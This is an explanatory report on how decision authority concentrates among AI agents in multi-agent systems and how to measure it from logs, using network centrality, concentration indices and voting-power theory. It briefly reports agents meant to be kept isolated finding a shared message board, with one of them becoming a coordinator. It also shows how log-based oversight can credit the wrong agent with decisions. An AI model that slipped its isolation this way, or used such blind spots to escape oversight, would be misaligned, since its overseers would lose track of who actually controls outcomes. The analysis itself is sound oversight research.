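# How decision authority concentrates in multi-agent AI systems, and how to detect it

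## What decision authority means in a group of AI agents

Decision authority in a group of AI agents is the power to settle what the group does. An agent here is a language model run in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so that it can send messages and take actions such as searching the web, editing a file or running a program. A multi-agent system is several agents that exchange messages or share work on the same task or related ones. Many such systems have an orchestrator, an agent assigned to split up the work, hand it out and combine the results. Others let the agents talk as equals, or run them side by side and pool their outputs.

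In any design, one agent can come to decide far more than its share of questions without anyone giving it that power. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a similar case from July 2026. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a shared message board, and one of them became a key coordinator, sending roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods.

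### The records agents leave

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes any agent system by four things: the agents, the environment they share, the communication topology (who can talk to whom) and the orchestration policy (the rules that coordinate them). A designer assigns authority through the topology and the policy. Finding out which agents held authority once the system was running requires looking at the log, which usually contains some mix of messages, assignments, tool calls and final decisions.

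The logging settings determine how much of that is recorded. One open logging format, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, has fields for an agent's name, the conversation it belongs to, and operations such as invoking another agent or executing a tool. The chat history and the agent's instructions are optional. A log without them might show that agent A called agent B forty times but not whether A was giving orders or asking for permission. None of the format's eight standard operation names covers accepting or rejecting an answer, so an investigator has to reconstruct such decisions from other entries.

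An interaction graph is a network, drawn from a log, whose nodes are agents and whose links are messages, assignments or delegations. The links have a direction and often a weight, such as the number of messages sent. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses separate line styles in its diagrams for direct communication between agents and for coordination through a change in the environment. The second kind is easy to miss. An agent that rewrites a shared plan steers everyone who reads it, but if it sends no messages, it appears uninvolved in a graph of messages. Centrality, a measure of how prominent a node's position in the network is, doesn't account for anything the graph leaves out.

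### Five kinds of control

In most of these systems, an agent may control any of five things without controlling the others, so asking "Who decides?" is too coarse.

| What the agent controls | What it does | What one could count |
|---|---|---|
| Which task the group takes up | Proposes plans that others adopt | Adopted proposals |
| Who does the task | Assigns or delegates work | Assignments that the recipient carried out |
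| What information others see | Summarises, forwards, withholds | Messages or files that reach others through it |
| Which answer the group accepts | Approves, rejects, merges | Final answers it chose |
| When work stops | Ends the run or orders another round | Runs it ended |

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) shows how the last two can overlap and still have different holders. In its experiment, teams of agents wrote market reports on laptops. The hierarchical version had five agents and written rules. A Manager agent could reject a colleague's work and send it back, at most twice per run. If the Critic agent approved the draft, the run ended at once. Otherwise the Manager chose when to end it, and in 13 of 43 runs it did so without the Critic's approval and before using both rejections. Neither agent alone controlled when a run ended.

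Control over information is the hardest of the five to see. Kim and colleagues point out that a single agent keeps everything in one continuous memory, whereas a team has to compress what it knows into messages. Whoever writes the summary decides what to leave out, so an agent with no approval rights can still determine the answer by omitting the alternatives.

### Formal and effective authority

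In the standard account, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". An AI agent has formal authority over a decision when the system's design or rules give it the right to make that decision. Its effective authority (Aghion and Tirole's "real" authority) is the degree to which its choices change what the system does.

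One of their examples is an outside member of a thesis jury, who has the right to reject the thesis. A member who starts paying attention only when the finished document arrives usually has no time left to form a judgement and accepts it, so the right to reject has no effect on the result.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate investigate a set of possible projects. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommends. An uninformed superior approves an informed subordinate's recommendation, because their interests overlap enough to make it better than a blind choice. If neither is informed, no project is chosen. So the subordinate, who has no formal authority, decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

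Suppose an orchestrator must approve each of 100 changes to a program but has time to understand only 20 of them. A worker agent understands 90 in every 100, independently of which ones the orchestrator understands. On average, the orchestrator decides 20 cases by its own judgement, the worker effectively decides 0.8 × 90 = 72, and the remaining 8, which neither understands, are not approved. The log will still list all 92 approvals as the orchestrator's.

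Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates: a superior with too many subordinates, urgent decisions, a superior's reputation for not interfering, and several superiors who each leave the checking to the others. Overload and urgency apply to AI agents with little adjustment. The theory's account of motives applies less clearly. In it, a subordinate works harder when the superior checks less, because he is then more likely to get the project he privately prefers, and it isn't obvious that a language model has such preferences. Rubber-stamping can happen without this motive, as long as the approver knows less than the agent making the proposal.

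Settings and job titles can also mislead about what one participant can do alone. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured this in three coding agents. They listed 599 consequential outcomes, such as opening a file of stored passwords or erasing something outside the project folder, and worked out the smallest groups of participants able to bring each one about. In OpenAI's Codex, moving from the approval modes to "Full Access" raised the number of possible outcomes only from 597 to 599, but the share the main agent could bring about alone rose from 53% to 100%. In OpenCode, a planning mode that restricts ordinary file editing left the same 537 outcomes within reach of a single participant, because the agent kept its access to the command line.

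This is a better guide than the mode's label, but it shows only what is possible, not how often it happens. In Codex's "Ask" mode, 279 outcomes need both the agent and the user. A user who clicks "approve" every time still counts as necessary for each one, although Aghion and Tirole would say that the agent has the real authority.

### Emergent authority

Darius and colleagues call behaviour emergent when it arises from the interaction of a system's components and cannot be deduced from any component alone. This report uses "emergent authority" more narrowly, to mean authority that the design did not assign and that arises from repeated interaction. An orchestrator that decides everything does not qualify, because the design gave it that role. An agent that happens to break one tie does not qualify either, because that is a single event. The worker in the example above could have emergent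 authority if the orchestrator checked less and less as the run went on.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) gives a clear example. Five agents with no assigned roles shared a forum while they tried to locate a hidden source of groundwater contamination. Each could submit an answer only once every 120 seconds, so submissions were scarce and the team had a reason to coordinate them. One agent divided the work, set rules for the whole team, settled disputes and ran a relay with a named step for each teammate. It did this for five hours and wrote 31 of the run's 56 instructions to named teammates.

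Such leaders were rare. Of 707 forum runs with the same model, 149 contained at least eight instructions to a named teammate, and one agent wrote most of those instructions throughout the run in only five. All five runs had small teams working on this task. It is also unclear whether leadership helped. The team's best score rose from 60.3 to 67.9 out of 100 while the agent was coordinating, then to 73.05 after its last post, and the run finished fourth of ten.

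Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, studied authority in a simulated village of 18 agents, with no leader and no voting, over 30 rounds. They measured an agent's authority by how often other agents adopted its proposals about who should do which work. Agents that proposed more had much more authority (a standardised coefficient of about 0.8), while how much an agent talked made almost no difference. The link between proposals and authority is partly built into the measure, since an agent that proposes nothing can have nothing adopted. The finding about talking is more useful, because it suggests that how much an agent talks is a poor indicator of its authority.

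### Why concentration matters, and when it helps

If most decisions run through one agent, its mistakes become the group's mistakes, and the group may stall if that agent fails. This single point of failure is worse when nobody knows it exists. Human overseers tend to watch the agent whose title suggests control, so in the approval example they would be reading the orchestrator's reasoning while the worker made 72 of the 92 choices.

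A group can also lose the independent checks that were the reason for using several agents. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) used language models to repeat a well-known experiment in which people choose among 48 songs, either alone or knowing what others had chosen. It measured inequality between the songs' market shares on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and values near 1 mean that a few songs get nearly all the choices. Across 13 models, inequality averaged 0.446 when agents chose independently, 0.706 under weak social influence and 0.794 under strong influence. When 720 agents copy early choices, they supply far fewer than 720 independent opinions, and the agents that choose first gain influence even though no rule put them in charge.

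Concentrated authority is not bad in itself, and its benefit depends heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues compared team designs across 260 configurations with matched computing budgets. Teams amplified errors 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked them, but 4.4-fold when a central coordinator checked results. The centralised design beat a single agent by 80.8% on financial analysis, which splits neatly into parts. On step-by-step planning, every team design did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

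The experiment with laptop reports had the opposite result. Agachan and colleagues gave two versions of each team the same roles, models and data, and changed only whether the Manager could force a revision. The flat teams, whose Manager lacked that power, wrote clearer reports that were also slightly more useful (4.72 against 4.62 on a five-point scale, as rated by a panel of language models). The hierarchical teams, whose Manager had it, used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text that models process, and their reports contained 53% more hedging words. Their first drafts were indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports, so the revisions did the damage. Agachan and colleagues conclude that such authority helps when the manager can verify the work and hurts when it can only comment. Their data support the second claim better than the first, because both kinds of team already scored near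 the maximum on the facts that could be checked. Still, the explanation fits Kim and colleagues' result, in which the central agent was useful because it caught errors.

### Measuring concentration

Every measure of concentration starts from a list of shares that add up to 1, one for each agent. Four are in common use.

The top-*k* share is the sum of the *k* largest shares, or of the largest 10% of shares. It is easy to interpret but ignores how the rest is distributed.

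The Gini coefficient measures inequality. For shares that add up to 1, it is the sum of the absolute differences between every pair of agents' shares, divided by the number of agents. It is 0 when all shares are equal and cannot exceed (*n* − 1)/*n* with *n* agents, so a team of three scores only 0.67 even when one agent has all the authority.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares. It runs from 1/*n*, when all *n* agents have equal shares, to 1, when one agent has everything. Competition authorities apply it to markets and express shares as percentages, so their maximum is 10,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which score 2,600, or 0.26 on the scale used here.

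The effective number of deciders is 1 divided by that index. Political scientists call this measure the effective number of parties, which Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera introduced in 1979. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties*, a value of 4.14 means that power is as fragmented as it would be among 4.14 equal parties.

If three agents have shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, the index is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375, and 1/0.375 gives about 2.7 effective deciders. The pairwise differences add up to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.5, so the Gini coefficient is 0.5/3, or about 0.167.

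| Shares | Top-1 share | Gini | Herfindahl-Hirschman | Effective deciders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal | 33% | 0 | 0.333 | 3.0 |
| 50, 25, 25 | 50% | 0.167 | 0.375 | 2.7 |
| 60, 20, 20 | 60% | 0.267 | 0.440 | 2.3 |
| 50, 25, 25 and seven agents with 0 | 50% | 0.750 | 0.375 | 2.7 |

In the bottom row, seven idle agents join and nobody's influence changes. The effective number stays the same, but the Gini coefficient jumps from 0.167 to 0.75, so comparing Gini values between teams of different sizes is risky. *A Sociophysics Approach to Measuring Democracy* (2026) notes that the coefficient also doesn't depend on the total, so ten agents that each made one decision score the same as ten that each made a thousand.

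Very different distributions can produce the same effective number, and the number is misleading when one agent holds a majority. Suppose three agents hold 60, 20 and 20 percent of the votes, and a simple majority wins. The first agent decides everything, yet the formula gives 2.3 deciders. Dumont and Caulier (2005), in *The Effective Number of Relevant Parties*, fixed this by replacing seats in the formula with voting power, which is roughly how often a voter can change the result. The formula then gives exactly 1 for this example.

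Their repair changes the inputs and keeps the arithmetic the same. All four measures require first choosing what to count, and that choice can matter more than the choice of formula. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) found, at one moment, a Gini coefficient of 0.58 for a score that was evened out by taxes and refunds, and 0.75 for the number of entries each agent had created, though the margins of error overlap because there were so few agents. In the groundwater team, the leading agent looks dominant by share of instructions written (55%), but the number of posts in which teammates named each agent is much closer, at 302 for the leader and 248 for the runner-up. *Silo-Bench* (2026) counts incoming messages and calls an agent an emergent leader if it receives more than 1.5 times the average, so an agent that mostly answers requests for help could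 qualify as easily as one that gives orders.

In the approval example, counting approvals gives the orchestrator a share of 100%, an index of 1 and one effective decider. Counting whose judgement settled each of the 92 cases gives the worker the larger share, 78% to the orchestrator's 22%, or about 1.5 effective deciders. The log records the approvals, but calculating the second set of shares requires finding out what the orchestrator would have done if the worker had proposed something else.

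## Leavitt's communication experiments and power from network position

Predicting who will decide from who can communicate with whom is quicker than reconstructing what an orchestrator would have done in each case. The idea goes back to Alex Bavelas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who suggested in 1948 that a central position in a small group's communication network gives a person influence, as Freeman recounts in *Centrality in Social Networks* (1978). Harold Leavitt, whose doctoral thesis Bavelas supervised, tested the idea in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (1949) and published the experiment as a journal article in 1951.

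### The common-symbol experiment

Leavitt divided 100 MIT undergraduates into 20 groups of five. Each group sat at a round table with partitions between the seats, so that members couldn't see one another, and passed written notes through slots. By blocking some of the slots, Leavitt could impose any pattern of channels he liked. He ran five groups in each of four patterns:

- Circle: each member can write to two neighbours, and the links form a ring.
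- Chain: the five sit in a line, and the two at the ends have one neighbour each.
- Y: three members link to a junction, and one of those three also links to the fifth member.
- Wheel: four members link to a hub and to nobody else. (There is no rim. Network researchers also call this pattern a star.)

In the task, each member had a card showing five of six symbols. A different symbol was missing from each card, so exactly one appeared on all five cards. A trial ended when every member had thrown a switch for the symbol he thought was on all the cards. Each group did 15 trials in about 50 minutes, and Leavitt told them they were competing with other groups on speed. Nobody had a title. Members could see their own open channels but not the whole pattern, and Leavitt changed which booth took which position from group to group, in case the booth itself made a difference.

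Five people can solve this problem in eight messages under any of the four patterns, with four messages to bring the information to one person and four to send the answer out. If they send messages simultaneously, the circle needs only three rounds (and 14 messages), while the wheel needs five rounds because the hub has to write to the others one at a time. Leavitt therefore expected the circle to be the fastest pattern, but it was not.

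| | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct trial, seconds (mean of groups) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages in a correct trial (mean) | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors over 15 trials (mean) | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors over the last 8 trials (mean) | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Enjoyment of one's own job, 0 to 100 (mean) | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

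The speed result is the weakest of these, and much less clear than the difference in messages. Writing and passing notes took up most of the time in every pattern, and groups varied widely. On the last trial, the chain groups took from 28 to 220 seconds. Leavitt did not think he had really tested the patterns for speed.

The wheel's overall satisfaction score obscures a large difference between positions. People at the hub rated their job at 97 on average, while the averages for the four outer positions ranged from 20 to 42.5. The circle made the most errors but also corrected the largest share of them (61%), probably because each member had two sources to compare, whereas outer members of the wheel heard only from the hub.

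### A leader without an appointment

Before they could talk to one another, the members answered a questionnaire on whether their group had a leader and, if so, who it was. In the wheel, 23 of the 25 members named the hub, and the other two named nobody. In the Y, 17 named the junction. In the chain, 12 named the person in the middle. Only about half of the circle's members named anyone, and their choices were spread over all five positions.

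Leavitt had also kept the notes, which show who made the decisions, not just who was seen as a leader. In the last three trials, no hub of a wheel or junction of a Y received an answer from anyone else, so the people in those positions had worked it out themselves. The person in the middle of the chain received an answer from a neighbour four times, so neighbours were still making some of the decisions there.

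In Leavitt's explanation, a leader can emerge without anyone wanting to lead. After the first round of notes, the hub is the only person who can have all the information. The others find that answers always come from him, so they stop trying to work anything out and send him their data. Most wheel groups had settled into this pattern by the fourth or fifth trial. In the chain, a neighbour of the middle person can sometimes get the answer just as early, so people take longer to notice a difference between them.

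Since the groups had no appointed leaders and the members were similar students, position is the most plausible cause of the pattern, even with only five groups in each condition. Position did not fully determine people's roles, however. Some people in the middle of the chain tried to avoid responsibility by passing all the information to a neighbour, and occasionally they succeeded. Leavitt also mentions unpublished work in which groups had an incentive to save messages instead of time, and circles then solved the problem in the minimum of eight messages. That is possible only if one person collects all the information first, so these circles must have settled on a collector even though no position in a circle is more central than another.

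More freedom to communicate did not reliably produce a centre, though. Shaw and Rothschild (1956), in *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets*, kept groups in the same network for several days. Groups in a star organised around the centre, but groups in which everyone could write to everyone mostly continued to do so. Freeman reports that by 1968 a review of the many experiments that followed Leavitt's had concluded that their results were neither consistent nor cumulative. Freeman still thinks centrality matters to how groups organise themselves for at least some kinds of problem.

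The experiment is also limited in what it can show about authority because the common-symbol problem has only one right answer. Replacing one competent hub with another would not change the result, so the hub's effective authority is visible mainly when he makes a mistake. In one of the five wheel groups, members began saving time by sending only the symbol missing from their card, and the hub mistook these symbols for answers and passed them on. The group was stuck for several trials and accounts for most of the wheel's surprisingly high error count.

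Adoption of the same shortcut hints that network position also affected control over a group's method. Members discovered it in two of the circle groups, and all five members adopted it in both. Members of four wheel groups also discovered it, but only one of those groups adopted it unanimously, and in at least one a member who suggested it was told not to use it. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

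### Putting a number on position

Degree, the simplest measure of centrality, is the number of other members someone is directly linked to. Freeman treats it as an index of potential activity.

Betweenness measures how often a member is on the shortest route between two others. For each pair of other members *i* and *j*, let *g*(*ij*) be the number of shortest routes between them and *g*(*ij*, *k*) the number of those that pass through member *k*. The betweenness of *k* is the sum of *g*(*ij*, *k*)/*g*(*ij*) over all pairs. If a pair has two shortest routes and *k* is on one of them, that pair adds one half.

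This is easy to do by hand for Leavitt's patterns. In the wheel, the four outer members form six pairs, and every pair connects through the hub, so the hub scores 6 and the others score 0. In the chain A–B–C–D–E, C lies between A and D, A and E, B and D, and B and E, so it scores 4. B lies between A and each of C, D and E, so it scores 3, as does D by symmetry. The ends score 0. In the Y, C is the junction, linked to A, B and D, and E is behind D. C lies between every pair of the others except D and E, so it scores 5. D lies between E and each of A, B and C, so it scores 3. In the circle, each member lies only between its two neighbours and scores 1.

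Eigenvector centrality counts links to well-connected members more heavily. Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, writes it as λ*e*ᵢ = Σⱼ *R*ᵢⱼ*e*ⱼ, where *R*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *i* and *j* are linked and 0 otherwise. Each member's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, and λ is the constant that makes the equations consistent (normally the largest one that works). For the wheel, a hub score of 2 and outer scores of 1 satisfy the equations with λ = 2. The hub's neighbours' scores add up to 4, which is 2 × 2, and each outer member's only neighbour has a score of 2, which is 2 × 1.

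| Position | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector (highest in pattern = 1) | Times named leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel: hub | 4 | 6 | 1 | 23 |
| Wheel: each outer member | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Y: junction C | 3 | 5 | 1 | 17 |
| Y: D | 2 | 3 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Y: A and B | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 each |
| Y: E | 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Chain: middle C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Chain: B and D | 2 | 3 | 0.87 | 4 and 2 |
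| Chain: A and E | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Circle: each member | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 6 |

Freeman also defines a centralisation score for a whole network. It is the sum of the differences between the highest centrality and each member's, divided by the largest sum possible in a network of that size. For betweenness with five members, the wheel has the largest sum, 4 × 6 = 24, so it scores 1. The Y's sum is (5 − 3) + 5 + 5 + 5 = 17, so it scores 17/24, or 0.71. The chain's sum is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, so it scores 0.42, and the circle scores 0. Members' agreement on who led them followed the same order, from most in the wheel to least in the circle.

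Betweenness does better than degree here, since degree can't separate the chain's middle from its neighbours. But a position can have high betweenness without exercising control. In the Y, D has a betweenness of 3, half the possible maximum, yet according to Leavitt it only relayed information to the junction and answers back. D could have withheld or altered a message, and Freeman accordingly calls betweenness a measure of *potential* for control. He regards activity, control and independence as three competing theories of why centrality matters. Leavitt preferred independence, and his own index was based on short distances to everyone else, which Freeman calls closeness. Leavitt's experiments can't decide among these theories, because they used only four small patterns and nearly every measure is highest at the same position.

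### When the middle is a weak position

A person can tell one neighbour something and still tell another, but in many other dealings, a deal with one partner rules out a deal with another. For dealings of this kind, an experiment published in 1983 by Karen Cook, Richard Emerson and colleagues produced the main objection to equating centrality with power. As Bonacich describes it, linked pairs in a five-person network bargained over how to divide 24 points, and each person could close only one deal per round. Some other pairs could divide only 8 points, and Bonacich leaves these links out of his centrality scores. Without them, the network has the same shape as Leavitt's chain.

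This time the positions next to the centre, B and D, had an advantage over the centre, C. When B or D dealt with C, they took 13.97 of the 24 points on average and left C with 10.03. When they dealt with the person at their end of the chain, they took 15.43 and left 8.57. In simulations of the same network and of larger ones with 7, 10 and 13 positions, the positions next to the centre also had an advantage over the centre.

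B and D have the advantage because they can always find a partner. A can deal for 24 points only with B, and E only with D. At most two such deals can happen in a round, and each must involve B or D, so at least one of A, C and E goes without. Having two possible partners helps C, but both can deal with someone else. Bonacich later built a computer demonstration, *Exchange Networks* (2011), in which anyone excluded from a round offers more in the next and anyone included offers less. Under such a rule, B and D can keep lowering their offers.

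How much people use such an advantage may depend on whether they bargain. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* predicted that people would use power less in reciprocal exchange than in binding negotiated deals, and a laboratory experiment partly supported its predictions. This matters for AI agents because they often help one another without first agreeing on what they will get in return.

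### Bonacich's measure with a negative parameter

Bonacich's reply was to keep the idea that a member's score depends on its neighbours' scores and to let that dependence be negative. In his measure, each link is worth a fixed amount α plus β times the neighbour's own score:

*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *R*ᵢⱼ(α + β*c*ⱼ)

Solving these equations for all members together gives

*c*(α, β) = α(*I* − β*R*)⁻¹*R***1**

where *R* is the table of links, *I* is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of ones. α only rescales the scores. The sign of β says whether a well-connected neighbour is an asset. It is positive for communication, where a well-informed contact has more to pass on, and negative for bargaining, where a contact with many alternatives can demand more. If β is 0, the score is simply proportional to degree.

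For the five-person chain, with α set to 1:

| β | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.3 | 0.55 | 1.51 | 1.10 | 1.51 | 0.55 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

At β = 0.5, each of C's two links is worth 1 + 0.5 × 14 = 8, so C scores 16 and ranks first, as it did in Leavitt's experiment. At β = −0.5, each link is worth 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so C scores 0 and ties with the ends, although it did better than they did in the bargaining experiment. The row for β = −0.3 matches the full order of the bargaining results, with B and D first, then C, then the ends. The size of β therefore matters as well as its sign.

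The formula can be expanded into α(*R***1** + β*R*²**1** + β²*R*³**1** + …), which counts direct contacts, then contacts of contacts, and so on. When β is positive, each further step counts for less, and β can be read as the probability that someone who receives a message passes it on to any given contact. If α is also 1, the score is the expected number of communications that a member sets off. The expansion works only if the absolute value of β is smaller than 1/λ for the largest λ, which is about 0.58 for this chain.

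A negative β has no such interpretation, and this is where the measure is most open to criticism. In the seven-person network, no value of β changes the ranking, so the centre stays on top. Bonacich gets the observed result only by making some of the links one-way, a change he calls ad hoc, and setting β at about −0.4 or below. But in the 13-person network, even a slightly positive β works. Rodan, in *Choosing the 'β' Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure* (2011), notes that the literature gives little guidance on the choice. Researchers can usually justify the sign in advance from the kind of exchange involved. But a precise value chosen to match the known outcome only describes that outcome and shouldn't count as a prediction.

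Bonacich cautions that his scores reflect only network position, so they can badly mislead if members also differ in their rights and duties or in the quality of what they supply. The same caution applies to every measure in this section.

### Which links to draw from an agent log

The obvious graph to draw from an agent log shows who writes to whom. If an orchestrator exchanges messages with four workers who never write to one another, the graph is Leavitt's wheel. The orchestrator has a betweenness of 6, and the network has a centralisation score of 1. Both scores depend only on who writes to whom, so they would be the same if the orchestrator approved everything without reading it.

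The graph also looks the same whether the orchestrator needs a different piece of work from each of the four workers or asks all four for the same answer and uses one. In the first case the links complement each other, and a positive β makes sense. In the second the workers are alternatives, as in the bargaining experiment, and the presence of the others weakens each one. An investigator can't tell the two cases apart from message counts and has to examine the task. Logs also record only the links that agents used, but a partner's power may rest on links it could have used instead.

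The direction of links also affects the scores. Bonacich gives the example of a hierarchy in which A has one subordinate, B, who has two of his own. Counting direct subordinates puts B ahead of A by 2 to 1. With links pointing from superior to subordinate and α = 1, A's score is 1 + 2β, so A overtakes B once B passes on more than half of A's orders. If the investigator drew a link for every message instead, a progress report from a subordinate would count as much as an order to one. Bonacich and Lloyd (2001), in *Eigenvector-like measures of centrality for asymmetric relations*, warn against using eigenvector centrality when links are one-way and some positions receive none, and propose an alternative. In such a strict hierarchy, the only possible λ is 0, so the equation gives no usable ranking.

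Dependence between agents is a better indicator of authority than contact. One can draw an arrow from agent X to agent Y when Y's next step relies on something X produced, and leave out greetings, acknowledgements and status updates. For final answers, Leavitt's notes suggest more specifically tracing where the accepted answer first appeared and who only forwarded it. By the end, the hubs in his experiments sent out answers but never received any. An orchestrator that repeatedly receives finished answers and passes them on unchanged has the same position in the message graph, but the arrows for those answers start with the workers. Whether a central position predicts influence among language models is a separate experimental question, and the answer depends heavily on which of these links the experimenters count.

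## The EEC Council, the Pirate Party and power from votes

When a group decides by voting, its rules are enough to calculate how often each member's choice would change the result, without drawing a graph. The classic example is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community (EEC), where ministers from six countries voted on the community's laws. For 15 years, one of the six countries had a vote that could never change a result under the Council's main rule.

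### Luxembourg's vote

The *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Where the treaty required a qualified majority, a proposal from the European Commission, the community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes. These weights applied from 1958 to 1972. They seem to have favoured Luxembourg, which had a quarter as many votes as West Germany but paid only 0.2% of the community's budget, compared with West Germany's 28%.

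Luxembourg's single vote could change the result only when the other votes in favour came to exactly 11. The other five members each had an even number of votes, so their total was always even and Luxembourg was never pivotal.

France was pivotal when the other votes in favour came to at least 8 but less than 12. Leaving Luxembourg aside, five combinations did this: West Germany and Italy (8 votes), either of them with both Belgium and the Netherlands (8), and both of them with either Belgium or the Netherlands (10). Luxembourg could vote either way in each, so France was pivotal in 10 of the 32 combinations of the others' votes. Belgium was pivotal only when the Netherlands and exactly two of the large countries voted in favour, which happened in 6 of 32 combinations.

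Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, proposed essentially this measure in 1946. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, write it as

ψᵢ = (combinations of the others' votes in which *i* is pivotal) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

where *n* is the number of members. Penrose began from the idea that powerful voters get their way more often. If every member tosses a fair coin, France is on the winning side in 42 of the 64 possible divisions, Belgium in 38 and Luxembourg in 32. Luxembourg's 32 are pure luck, because a coin that nobody counts also matches half the results. Doubling the success rate and subtracting 1 removes the luck. For France, 2 × 42/64 − 1 = 5/16, the same as 10/32.

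Penrose's work went unnoticed for decades, and several people reinvented parts of it, as Felsenthal and Machover (2004) recount in *Voting Power Measurement*. One was the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who asked in 1965 whether weighted voting could satisfy the US Supreme Court's demand that every person's vote count equally. The Banzhaf index, βᵢ = ψᵢ/Σⱼψⱼ, rescales the scores to add up to 1. The six countries are pivotal 10, 10, 10, 6, 6 and 0 times, 42 in total, so each large country has 10/42 = 5/21 of the power, Belgium and the Netherlands have 3/21 each, and Luxembourg has 0.

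The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik had published a different index in 1954, which applies to voting a more general formula, the Shapley value. To calculate it, imagine that the members join the yes side one at a time in random order. The member whose votes bring the total up to the quota is pivotal, and the index is the share of all orders in which that happens:

φᵢ = Σ (*s* − 1)!(*n* − *s*)!/*n*!

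The sum runs over every winning group that would lose without *i*, and *s* is the size of the group. Luxembourg's vote never changes the outcome, so one can leave it out and count the 120 orders of the other five members. Belgium is pivotal when it comes fourth, after the Netherlands and two large countries. There are three possible pairs of large countries, and the three members ahead of Belgium can come in six orders, which makes 18 orders in total. The Netherlands is also pivotal in 18, and the three large countries share the remaining 84, or 28 each. The index is therefore 28/120 = 14/60 for a large country and 18/120 = 9/60 for Belgium or the Netherlands.

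| | Votes | Share of votes | Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |

Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter (2014) report the same values in *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond*. The result changes, however, for decisions that did not require a Commission proposal, because the treaty required the 12 votes to come from at least four members. The three large countries had enough votes but needed a fourth member, which could be Luxembourg. Luxembourg is pivotal only in that combination, which raises its Banzhaf index from 0 to 1/42.

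More votes do not always mean more power, either. By 1981 the community had ten members and a quota of 45 out of 63. Felsenthal and Machover point out that Luxembourg, which now had two votes, had exactly the same power as Denmark and Ireland, which had three each. Luxembourg also gained power in three enlargements, although new members usually dilute the power of existing ones. Felsenthal and Machover attribute this mostly to blunders in allocating the weights.

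### The same sums for a panel of agents

Suppose four agents vote on whether to accept an answer. The orchestrator has two votes, three workers have one each, and acceptance takes three votes. The orchestrator is pivotal when one or two workers vote in favour, which happens in 6 of the 8 combinations of their votes. A worker is pivotal when the other agents cast exactly two votes in favour, which happens in 2 of 8 combinations, either because only the orchestrator is in favour or because only the other two workers are. The counts for the four agents are 6, 2, 2 and 2, so the orchestrator has 40% of the votes but a Banzhaf index of 6/12, or 50% of the power.

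The orchestrator's Shapley-Shubik index is also 50%, because it is pivotal when it comes second or third in a random order of the four agents, which happens half the time. Dumont and Caulier recommend applying the formula for the effective number of deciders to power instead of votes, which lowers the number from about 3.6 to 3.0.

If the three workers are copies of one model and always vote alike, the orchestrator is never pivotal, even though the number of votes each agent has and the quota are unchanged. The workers' three votes are enough to pass a proposal without the orchestrator, and the orchestrator's two votes are too few to pass one without the workers.

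The two indices agree on the orchestrator's share but rest on different assumptions about how the others vote. The Banzhaf index assumes that each member votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no. The political scientist Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that the Shapley-Shubik index equals a member's chance of being pivotal if everyone votes yes with the same probability, which is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. Agreement is much more common under the second assumption, where six voters have a 2 in 7 chance of a unanimous vote, compared with 2 in 64 under the first.

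| How the three workers vote | Chance that the orchestrator is pivotal |
|---|---|
| Each tosses its own fair coin | 3/4 |
| Separate tosses, all with the same unknown bias | 1/2 |
| Always alike | 0 |

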